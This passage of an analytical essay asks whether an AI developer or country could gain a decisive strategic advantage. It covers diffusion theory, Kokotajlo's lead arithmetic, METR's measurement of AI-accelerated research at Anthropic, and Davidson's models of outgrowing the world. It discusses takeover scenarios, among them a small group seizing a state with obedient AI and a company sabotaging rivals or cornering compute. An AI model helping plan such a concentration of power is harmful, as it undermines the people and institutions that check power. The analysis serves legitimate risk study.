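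The United States also had far more people, land and fuel than Britain and might have overtaken it even with worse colleges, which weakens the American case as evidence for Ding's theory. If the theory is still correct, inventing the best AI would not be enough to put a country ahead. However, the theory is about gradual changes in economic rank, and it sets no limit on how far ahead the country that spreads AI fastest could get. Ding thought that AI might not affect national productivity for four decades, which would mean the 2050s if counted from the deep learning advances of the 2010s.

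### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the history of electricity to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan restated the argument at a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide AI's progress into four stages: better models, products that use the models, early adoption, and finally adaptation, in which organizations, jobs and laws change. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He expects companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to repeat the mistake of factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

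His account of software engineering shows how large the obstacle can be. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. Engineers spent the rest deciding what to build, then checking it, delivering it and keeping it running. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

With p = 1/3 and s = 10, this is about 1.43, and it cannot exceed 1.5 however quickly AI writes code. The limit disappears if AI learns to do the other two thirds of the work, so the argument depends on how long that takes.

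Narayanan expects adoption to take a while because AI models are becoming reliable only slowly. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, because a company can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. If it might fail at any task, someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

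Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance from AI that improves itself. So anyone who expects such a discontinuity can accept everything he says about the present and still fear a decisive actor.

### How fast people are adopting AI

Individuals took up AI much faster than they took up electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. Electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes after twenty years. It spread more slowly mostly because a house needed wiring and a power station nearby, whereas ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections.

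Only 3 percent of American firms were adopting AI in the Census Bureau's 2018 survey, according to Stanford HAI. That was four years before ChatGPT, so the figure is a poor guide to the present. A count of adopters also doesn't show how many have reorganized their work, which is what eventually produced the gains from electricity.

In his talk for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes a huge gap between what people in various occupations could do with AI and what they actually do with it. Many companies that rushed to automate their business processes with agents have since run into limits, costs and legal liabilities, for instance when an agent deleted data the business was using. David's history of electrification would lead one to expect this of companies that adopt a new technology without reorganizing their work around it. Another possible explanation is that the agents are less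 useful than the buyers hoped. Narayanan suspects that disappointed users know something about AI's practical limits that the industry doesn't.

An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a bank that wants AI to approve loans has to connect it to old records, choose who checks its decisions, retrain or dismiss staff, and satisfy a regulator. These changes depend on each other, so the bank may gain little until it has made most of them.

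Still, a new company can organize itself around AI from the start, as the new factories of the 1920s did around motors, and a software company can reorganize without replacing a building. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help plan and carry out the reorganization. Forty years therefore seems too long an estimate for most office work, although hospitals and courts could easily take decades.

### Advantages that do not depend on the wider economy

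Slow adoption limits a leader only if its advantage comes from the economy as a whole. Steam gave Britain a military advantage before it had much effect on the economy. Steamers such as the *Nemesis* helped Britain win its 1839–42 war with China, when steam was adding only about 0.2 percentage points a year to British growth, almost all of it from railways and stationary engines. Crafts calls the contribution of steamships before 1850 "entirely trivial". Steamships used so much coal that they had little room for cargo on long voyages, but warships did not need to make a profit. Britain needed only a few of them and did not have to redesign its factories to use them.

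Slow adoption in China also helped the British. China had no steam warships of its own and took decades to build a modern fleet. When rivals are slow to adopt a technology, a leader that moves quickly in a few important places can stay ahead for longer. People who use delay as an argument against a decisive actor usually mean delay in the leader's own economy, which gives rivals time to catch up.

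An AI company or an army could be such a place. The company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to reorganize. An intelligence agency could use AI to break into foreign computers while most foreign businesses were still running trial projects. This would be easier if the people defending those computers had not yet adopted AI. Figures on how many businesses use AI don't help estimate either danger.

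The gradualists answer that no laboratory is self-sufficient. Investors will keep funding tens of billions of dollars of compute a year only if they expect customers to pay eventually. Chips and electricity come from suppliers who can expand only so fast. A laboratory also has to test many of its ideas in the physical world. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and computers cannot replace them. He adds that AI research draws on the work of hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, so a company that automated its own staff would not have replaced the whole field. Steam power had similar limits. Engineers were running high-pressure engines in Cornish mines early in the nineteenth century, but mill owners had to wait until the 1840s for boilers that made such engines worth buying.

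The argument about money is strong while a developer still spends more than it earns. But customers can pay for AI without reorganizing anything, as ChatGPT's subscribers do, and a government that wanted the result badly enough could fund the whole project. The need for physical tests is a more lasting obstacle, although it slows drugs, factories and missiles far more than software. A team that writes a hacking tool can try it on a copy of the target's software within hours.

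Slow adoption therefore gives less protection the more power a leader could gain through computers alone. Computers might be enough to cripple a country's banks or steal its military plans. To disarm a nuclear power, the leader would probably also need large numbers of new weapons. The factories to make them could take years to build, and rivals could watch the construction by satellite.

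## How long a lead must last when progress speeds up

Leaks, trade and slow adoption give followers time to catch up, but the time they need depends on how fast the leader is moving. A large European state ten years behind Britain in 1830 could still defend itself. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, as in Christiano's slogan, a company one year behind could be as badly off as a country 10 to 100 years behind Britain. Kokotajlo based his 2019 essay, which AI Impacts also published, on this comparison, but he later found a serious mistake in it.

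### A thirty-year lead at a faster pace

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan and argued that a decisive actor could appear anyway. His argument has four steps:

1. In the industrial era, a great power with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years gives the same advantage.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology today.
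4. One project could plausibly keep such a lead for several years, because a company leaks less than a whole economy does.

To defend the first step he borrowed Elo ratings from chess. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's chance of winning, ignoring draws, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is about 91 percent for a difference of 400 points. Kokotajlo guessed that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would give them a 15 percent chance. He then imagined the whole of Germany in 1939 arriving in the world of 1910, and put it about 400 points above everyone else together. The ratings are guesses, but the idea behind them is easy to follow, since in 1910 no army had tanks and the few military aeroplanes were flimsy.

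His other main example is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those obsolete a decade or so later. This continued through HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could defeat an entire fleet of the old type. He added that any great power of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. On his account, nobody took over the world because no great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others.

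The naval history also suggests why nobody did. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a better one the following year. Germany had its own dreadnoughts in service within three years of Britain's. One reader of the essay said a better design was worth little in this period, because every navy with large enough shipyards adopted it and the competition started again. He thought a lasting gap in AI would more likely come from the means of production than from a few secret algorithms. His remark is more worrying now than it was in 2019 because of the concentration of chips described earlier.

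Kokotajlo also sketched a possible transition in which the leading AI companies stop talking about their work, and several get enormous investments or come under government ownership. The leader begins a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months by the middle of the transition. He wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, however, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times the industrial pace for a six-month lead to reach his 30-year mark.

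### Objections to the thirty-year figure

Readers attacked the German example first. One argued that Germany in 1939 depended on a world economy that did not exist in 1910. It had stockpiled too little fuel and ammunition to finish conquering Europe, and the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality. On this view, German tanks would have won every battle until they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have captured western Europe before then and could have rebuilt its economy in another year or two.

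Nobody can settle that dispute, but the objection is stronger for a company than for a country. Another reader pointed out that if a modern aircraft manufacturer were sent back 30 years, it might not be able to build its own aircraft, because it buys materials and parts from other firms. Similarly, an AI company could be years ahead in software while using the same chips as everyone else. The importance of this depends on how much AI progress comes from software, which readers also disagreed about.

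The critic of the German example also cited Afghanistan, where he put the gap at close to 30 years because most of the serious weapons in the country when the United States invaded in 2001 dated from the Soviet war that had ended in 1989. The Taliban government fell within about two months, but the Taliban outlasted the occupation and returned to power in 2021. American governments had limited aims and patience, so we can't infer from this case what a determined conqueror could have done. It does show that a lead can be large enough to destroy a government but too small to control a country for good, and a decisive strategic advantage requires control.

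Nineteenth-century Russia is a better test because it was a great power. On Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, Russia in 1860 was slightly below Britain's 1750 level. Britain could not conquer it, even with a lead of more than a century. Russian weapons were far less out of date than Russian industry, because a government can buy or copy rifles long before most of its people work in factories. The 30-year figure, if it is right at all, must therefore refer to a lead in the technologies that decide wars.

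Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, raised a different problem with the 30-year figure, which comes from comparing great powers that already had a sizeable share of the world's resources. A country with an eighth of world output has to double three times to match the whole. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year in 2019 had about one part in 100,000 of world output, so it would have to double about 17 times, and the argument covers only the last three. AI developers have grown since then, but the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 is still only about one part in 2,000 of world output, which leaves 11 doublings to go.

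Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to how close somebody is to taking power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with far less than one part in 100,000 of the region's income, and he ruled it within three years. Grace answered that income matters more today because so much of what a conqueror needs is for sale. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened his enemies. Kokotajlo accepted that a smaller actor needs a longer lead, but he couldn't say how much longer.

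### The cost of keeping everything in-house

Kokotajlo had expected investors to support a secretive project for about five years, as Google's parent company supported DeepMind, an AI laboratory, while it lost money. Christiano's objection about trade helped him see that fast growth makes this harder. If the world economy doubled every year, a fixed fortune's share of it would fall to an eighth of its original level in three years, while rivals that sold their inventions would grow along with their customers.

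He then suggested that a government could solve the problem by taxing the whole economy to fund one secret project, whose budget would rise automatically as AI made everyone else richer. Christiano mostly accepted this. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a company could pull ahead in the same way.

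Christiano also thought that a project with more compute than all its rivals combined would account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than a company. If a much smaller share of compute were enough to take over the world, computers would be extremely cheap for what they could do, and other buyers should bid up the price. This is a good reason to expect competition for compute, but it doesn't guarantee a higher price, because most buyers value chips for the profits they bring and would not pay extra for a chance at world domination. A buyer who did want that chance might get the chips at the ordinary price.

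The two also disagreed about coalitions. Kokotajlo argued that a coalition of rivals would have to keep its research from the leader. A large coalition would leak, since the leader needs only one member willing to sell, while a small, secretive one would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage itself. Christiano thought the coalition would be the world economy, where firms already pay to use each other's inventions. But selling to everyone except the leader would require an embargo, and enforcing even a leaky one takes governments a lot of effort, as the chip controls show.

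### Idea leads and clock-time leads

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself reported a mistake that none of these critics found. In the fourth step of the argument, he had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. He still defended the first three steps.

If a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, the rival is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster for everyone, the field produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the rival only 0.3 years behind, or less than four months. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, the leader needs a three-year lead at that pace to have a decisive advantage, so its lead is a tenth of what it needs.

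The threshold is easier to understand when measured in ideas. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is three years at 1,000 a year. Speeding everything up therefore doesn't make a lead of 300 ideas any more decisive. To reach the threshold, the leader still has to find 2,700 more ideas that its rival doesn't find or copy. Kokotajlo thought that turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century would be almost as hard.

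His review uses cars to explain what happens in between. Two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car always reaches each point three seconds after the first. This corresponds to projects that keep all their ideas secret, so each project's progress depends only on its own discoveries. Now suppose 90 percent of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The wind stands for published research and everything else that both projects can use. The distance between the cars now grows only a little, and the second car's delay shrinks a great deal.

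We can put numbers on this with a simple model. As in Kokotajlo's version, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the ideas it has, and the two projects are otherwise equally good at research. Let h be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds in-house and keeps secret. Public discoveries reach both projects and leave the gap between them unchanged. Secret ones widen it, but only at a fraction h of the rate at which the leader's whole stock of ideas grows. If the pace of progress rises by a factor of k, the idea lead is multiplied by

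kʰ,

and the clock-time lead, roughly the idea lead divided by the pace, is divided by k^(1−h). The table starts from a lead of 300 ideas, worth three years.

| Share of new ideas found in-house and kept secret | Idea lead once progress is 10 times faster | Clock-time lead at that point | Speed-up needed to reach 3,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 380 | 4½ months | 10 billion times |
| 30% | 600 | 7 months | 2,200 times |
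| 50% | 950 | 11 months | 100 times |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 years | 10 times |

Within Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times, the leader reaches the threshold only if it makes at least half of its own progress and shares none of it. A smaller fraction is enough if it starts further ahead.

Kokotajlo nevertheless thought a decisive actor remained possible. He wrote that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. The table doesn't support him, but it assumes a rival that is equally good at research. If the leader finds 30 percent of its new ideas in-house, and the rival's own research expands the rival's stock of ideas at only 5 percent of the rate at which the leader's stock grows, the rival's stock settles at about 74 percent of the leader's (0.70 ÷ 0.95). From then on the idea lead grows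 as fast as everything else, and the clock-time lead stops shrinking. Whether the lead becomes decisive depends on how long the acceleration lasts. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore defensible for a company that does far more research than any single rival, but not for one of several similar companies.

The model treats all ideas as interchangeable. One reader objected that each ability has its own easy discoveries, which researchers make first, so progress comes in bursts as people turn to one ability after another. A project might then gain an overwhelming lead in a single important ability without being far ahead in general. Kokotajlo replied that the bursts may average out if taking over the world requires many abilities. If one ability is enough, they won't, and a total count of ideas would hide the danger.

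He also listed forces the model leaves out that could lengthen a lead. A leader attracts talent and investment, collects data from its customers and can lobby for rules that burden its competitors. He thought these forces would have to be very strong to overcome the effect of faster general progress. He became less sure of his original conclusion, but still thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past. A company might also gain control of a state instead of having to outmatch one.

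### How much AI speeds up research

With this correction, the source of a leader's progress matters more than its speed. If AI speeds up research at every company equally, it shortens leads measured in clock time, as the wind does in Kokotajlo's analogy. A company whose research AI speeds up much more than its rivals' has, in the same analogy, a better engine.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this research AI does. Its index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without a human. At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous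 in none. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Anthropic drew these figures from its own internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The 26 percent, which is Claude's share of the work inside one company, is easy to confuse with Kokotajlo's 30 percent, which is one company's share of all the relevant research.

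When AI does a quarter of the work, the whole doesn't speed up by any fixed amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. Narayanan described the same effect for software engineers.

OpenAI has a stated goal but no comparable index. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the aim of safely building an automated AI researcher, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the target date as March 2028. The target gives little indication of how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI now.

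METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has since examined the effect at Anthropic. It had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It studied test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

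METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

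METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why the estimate of total acceleration might be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, if automating further tasks speeds up research more. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

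Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A review by METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of judging such things. The larger and smaller figures could still both be right. By the formula given earlier for software engineers, if 55 percent of the work becomes 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes twice as fast.

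The company had been more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The August statement and METR's November estimate are therefore closer than they sound, and newer models account for part of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) notes that including the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

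Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Withholding it may well be the right safety decision, but it also means that at least one leading company is keeping secret some ideas about accelerating research that it believes its rivals lack, as Kokotajlo's argument requires.

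METR measured how fast one company's models improve on tests. Christiano's scale of 10 to 100 is about the whole economy, so the doubling on METR's measure is not a first step up that scale. Even if the models improved ten times as fast, factories, armies and most other companies could keep moving at close to their old pace.

### How far ahead the leading developers are

When METR included models from all developers, it calculated an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference besides Anthropic pulling away from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either would make a direct comparison of the two rates misleading.

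At least part of the recent acceleration is industry-wide. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. All the leading developers soon adopted these models, and an invention that everyone uses speeds up progress without lengthening anyone's lead in clock time.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead when AI doubles the pace of research. If the pace doubles for everyone and the leader stays ahead by the same amount of research, the lead shrinks to three months. If it doubles only for the leader, the follower is 18 months behind after one year and 30 months behind after two, measured at its own pace. Measuring a doubling at one company therefore doesn't show whether the lead will shrink or grow.

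Leads between the main developers have been short so far. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed ahead of other companies' released models for about a year. Since then, the best released model has come at different times from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These changes are evidence against one company steadily pulling away, but they only cover released models. The Indian Express reports that when METR published its findings, Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October 2026. A company's true lead could be several months longer than the lead of its released models, or shorter if its rivals are holding back better ones.

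*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of what models can do may not reflect how much of the real work models have taken over. They propose also tracking other signs, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. A government trying to detect a runaway leader would need such figures from every large developer, because it would learn little from a doubling at one company without knowing what the others were doing.

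Kokotajlo thought it would be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the relevant research. Nobody has good figures for research shares, but compute gives a rough idea. Counting only the five large American developers and the Chinese companies, Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 would give OpenAI a little over 20 percent and Google's laboratory at most about 30 percent. These shares are generous, because they leave out universities and smaller companies, and because developers use much of their compute to serve customers. Even so, one company may already be fairly close to Kokotajlo's figure. But it has at least one rival of similar size, and its lead over that rival, measured in clock time, shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless its own AI accelerates its research considerably more than the rival's does.

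## Whether one leader could outgrow everyone else

A country could also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by producing most of the world's output. Industrial growth did not lead to this, partly because it was roughly exponential, with each economy growing by a roughly constant percentage each year. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays fixed. If a country's economy was a fifth smaller than Britain's in the mid-nineteenth century and both grew at the same rate, it would still have been a fifth smaller a hundred years later.

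Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could change this. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, an economy can turn its output into more AI and robots, which produce more output. The extra labor alone would only make exponential growth faster, but a bigger economy also makes more discoveries, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

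In his simplest model, countries neither trade nor copy each other, and each one grows according to

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. This is the hyperbola from Christiano's argument, except that each country now has its own, and the biggest country reaches the steep part first. The table uses k = 0.01 and a leader that starts at twice the follower's size.

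| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower's output almost doubles, which is fairly good growth by ordinary standards. The follower reaches the leader's starting size in year 50, when the formula gives the leader infinite output. The leader stays 50 years ahead throughout, and it pulls away because its output grows so much in the last few years before year 50.

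Davidson also gives an example closer to today's economy. At 3 percent growth, a country whose economy is 50 percent bigger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it. Suppose both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years. The 14-year lead then spans seven doublings, so the leader is 2⁷ = 128 times as big and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output. The example assumes that the follower stays 14 years behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the delay shrinks if both countries draw on the same discoveries.

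### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a unit, so a bigger trading bloc should grow faster than a smaller one. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the others kept trading among themselves, together they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

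He thinks the United States and its allies already have that much. His figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. They add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

A narrow majority would also take a very long time to matter. By Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 51 percent of world output has to grow to almost 200 times its original size before it produces 90 percent, while a bloc that starts with 70 percent only has to grow sixfold. The argument is therefore much stronger if a leader in AI can first produce well over half of world output.

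### The comparison with Britain's rise

Davidson uses British history to argue that the United States could outgrow everyone else. He writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

Eight times 25 percent is 200 percent, so he can't be multiplying the share. He multiplies American output relative to everyone else's. At present the rest of the world produces three dollars for every one that the United States produces. If that ratio of 1 to 3 becomes 8 to 3, the United States has 8/11 of the total, or 73 percent. In general, a country with share s whose output grows r times as much as everyone else's ends up with a share of

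rs / (1 − s + rs).

When s is very small, this is almost the same as multiplying the share by r, so Davidson can take the factor from Britain's share and apply it to an American ratio. China has about 20 percent of world output, so a factor of eight would raise its share to two thirds.

The arithmetic is sound, but the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output took four centuries, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, according to Davidson's footnote. Maddison's estimates, given earlier, put the share at 2.9 percent in 1700, some sixty years before the first cotton-spinning machines. Counted in doublings, about half of the rise came before industrialization. The projection for the United States therefore depends heavily on the starting date.

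| Period of British growth | Growth relative to the rest of the world | American share after the same growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1900 (Davidson's figures) | 8.6 times | 74% |
| 1700–1870 (Maddison) | 3.3 times | 52% |
| 1820–1870 (Maddison) | 1.8 times | 38% |

Britain also grew by selling cotton cloth and other goods to a world much larger than itself. A country that already produces half the world's output can't sell most of its additional output abroad, so it would have to use much more of it at home.

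AI might raise growth far more than steam did, so these figures don't set an upper limit on the American share. But anyone who expects a 70 percent share for that reason is relying on a forecast about AI, and the British precedent adds very little to it.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs, and the chip supply chain is the clearest example, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output. Davidson answers that it could still keep its lead. If the United States had more than half of world output and stopped trading, and every country's output fell to a third of what it was, the United States would still have more than half. It could therefore use the threat of stopping trade to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead. He thinks it more likely that a leader would withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

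The loss would matter less in a fast-growing economy. An economy whose output falls to one third needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. That takes about 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as Davidson says it has done recently, but about 19 months if it doubles every year.

This answer depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. A country that leaves world trade loses all its foreign suppliers, while the others lose only one. If a leader with 60 percent of world output shrank to a third of its former size and everyone else shrank to two thirds, its share would drop to 43 percent. The other countries would then produce most of the world's output and, on Davidson's argument, would outgrow the leader.

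### Copying and the effort to stop it

Davidson finds copying the most convincing of the objections. Followers can adopt a discovery without repeating the work behind it, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. To prevent this, an American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Each sale makes the United States richer, but foreigners also learn something from it, and the seller has no reason to care about that.

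He expects the pressure to sell to be strong because AI does mental work, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If one American company controls the best AI, it can charge enough to keep most of the gains, but if several compete, the German factory may keep them. In both cases the robots are in Germany and build the next generation there.

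Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He doubts that the United States as it is now would make that effort, since many Americans would object to impoverishing themselves and other democracies for the sake of dominance. Two kinds of group might make it. The first is a coalition of countries. The United States and its allies could extend their chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind, or China and its partners could do the same to the United States and its allies. The second is a small group that could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade it wanted to.

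### The fear of being next

A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

He suggests four reasons they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use to exclude the rest. AI might let them make binding promises not to split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half from abandoning the other. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most persuasive.

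Government does not solve this problem for an alliance, though, and the obvious alliance has it from the start. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percent, almost exactly half. If AI raised its share even slightly, it could outgrow its allies next. Their governments would have to trust American intentions for as long as the alliance lasted.

Even a leader that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead, because technology may eventually reach limits and others would then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim nearly all of this energy or only about 60 percent.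 Claiming 60 percent would not increase the country's lead but could preserve it.

### A single company

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow everyone else. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, because it contains no competing businesses that want to sell to foreigners. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's compute, lobbying for helpful regulation or sabotaging its competitors.

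It would then need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times annual output, which is far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it ends up with

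$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson thought capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion becomes $1.7 trillion in nine months. If capital doubles every three months, it becomes $8 trillion in the same period. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow in the meantime.

The company needs to have more capital than the rest of the world by the time others' AI catches up, because people learn by building. Otherwise, the rest of the world will build more in the next round, learn more and then grow faster.

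Davidson revised the essay after a reader asked why he used the growth rate just after AGI, when the company's AI would still be improving. He now thinks the relevant time is just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. In the most plausible version he could construct, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and machines that initially double in a month, and the doubling time keeps falling. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, so the plan depends on it falling very fast. Davidson would still bet against the plan, but less confidently than before.

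### Sabotage and foreign factories

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson underestimates what a lead of a few months could achieve. His 2025 claim that leaks would dry up, described earlier, was part of his reply to this essay. He argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world from a six-month head start if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But when he tried to work through the Israeli case, in which Israel had 5 percent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, he conceded that the Americans would probably catch up quite fast.

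He supported the claim with the same kind of comparison as in 2019, arguing that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would correspond to a 50-year lead in military technology. The objection to his earlier essay applies here too, because a six-month lead today would shrink long before progress became that fast unless the leader made nearly all of its own discoveries and kept them to itself.

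Much of their disagreement is about how soon AI could transform physical industry. Davidson expects the gains from software to run out at some point, after which other countries would get equally good AI. Those countries could then catch up if the growth of robots and factories still had years to go. Kokotajlo expects the software gains and the industrial growth to overlap, so that by the time others had matching AI, the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth. He put the chance of superintelligent AI developing something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months at between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent.

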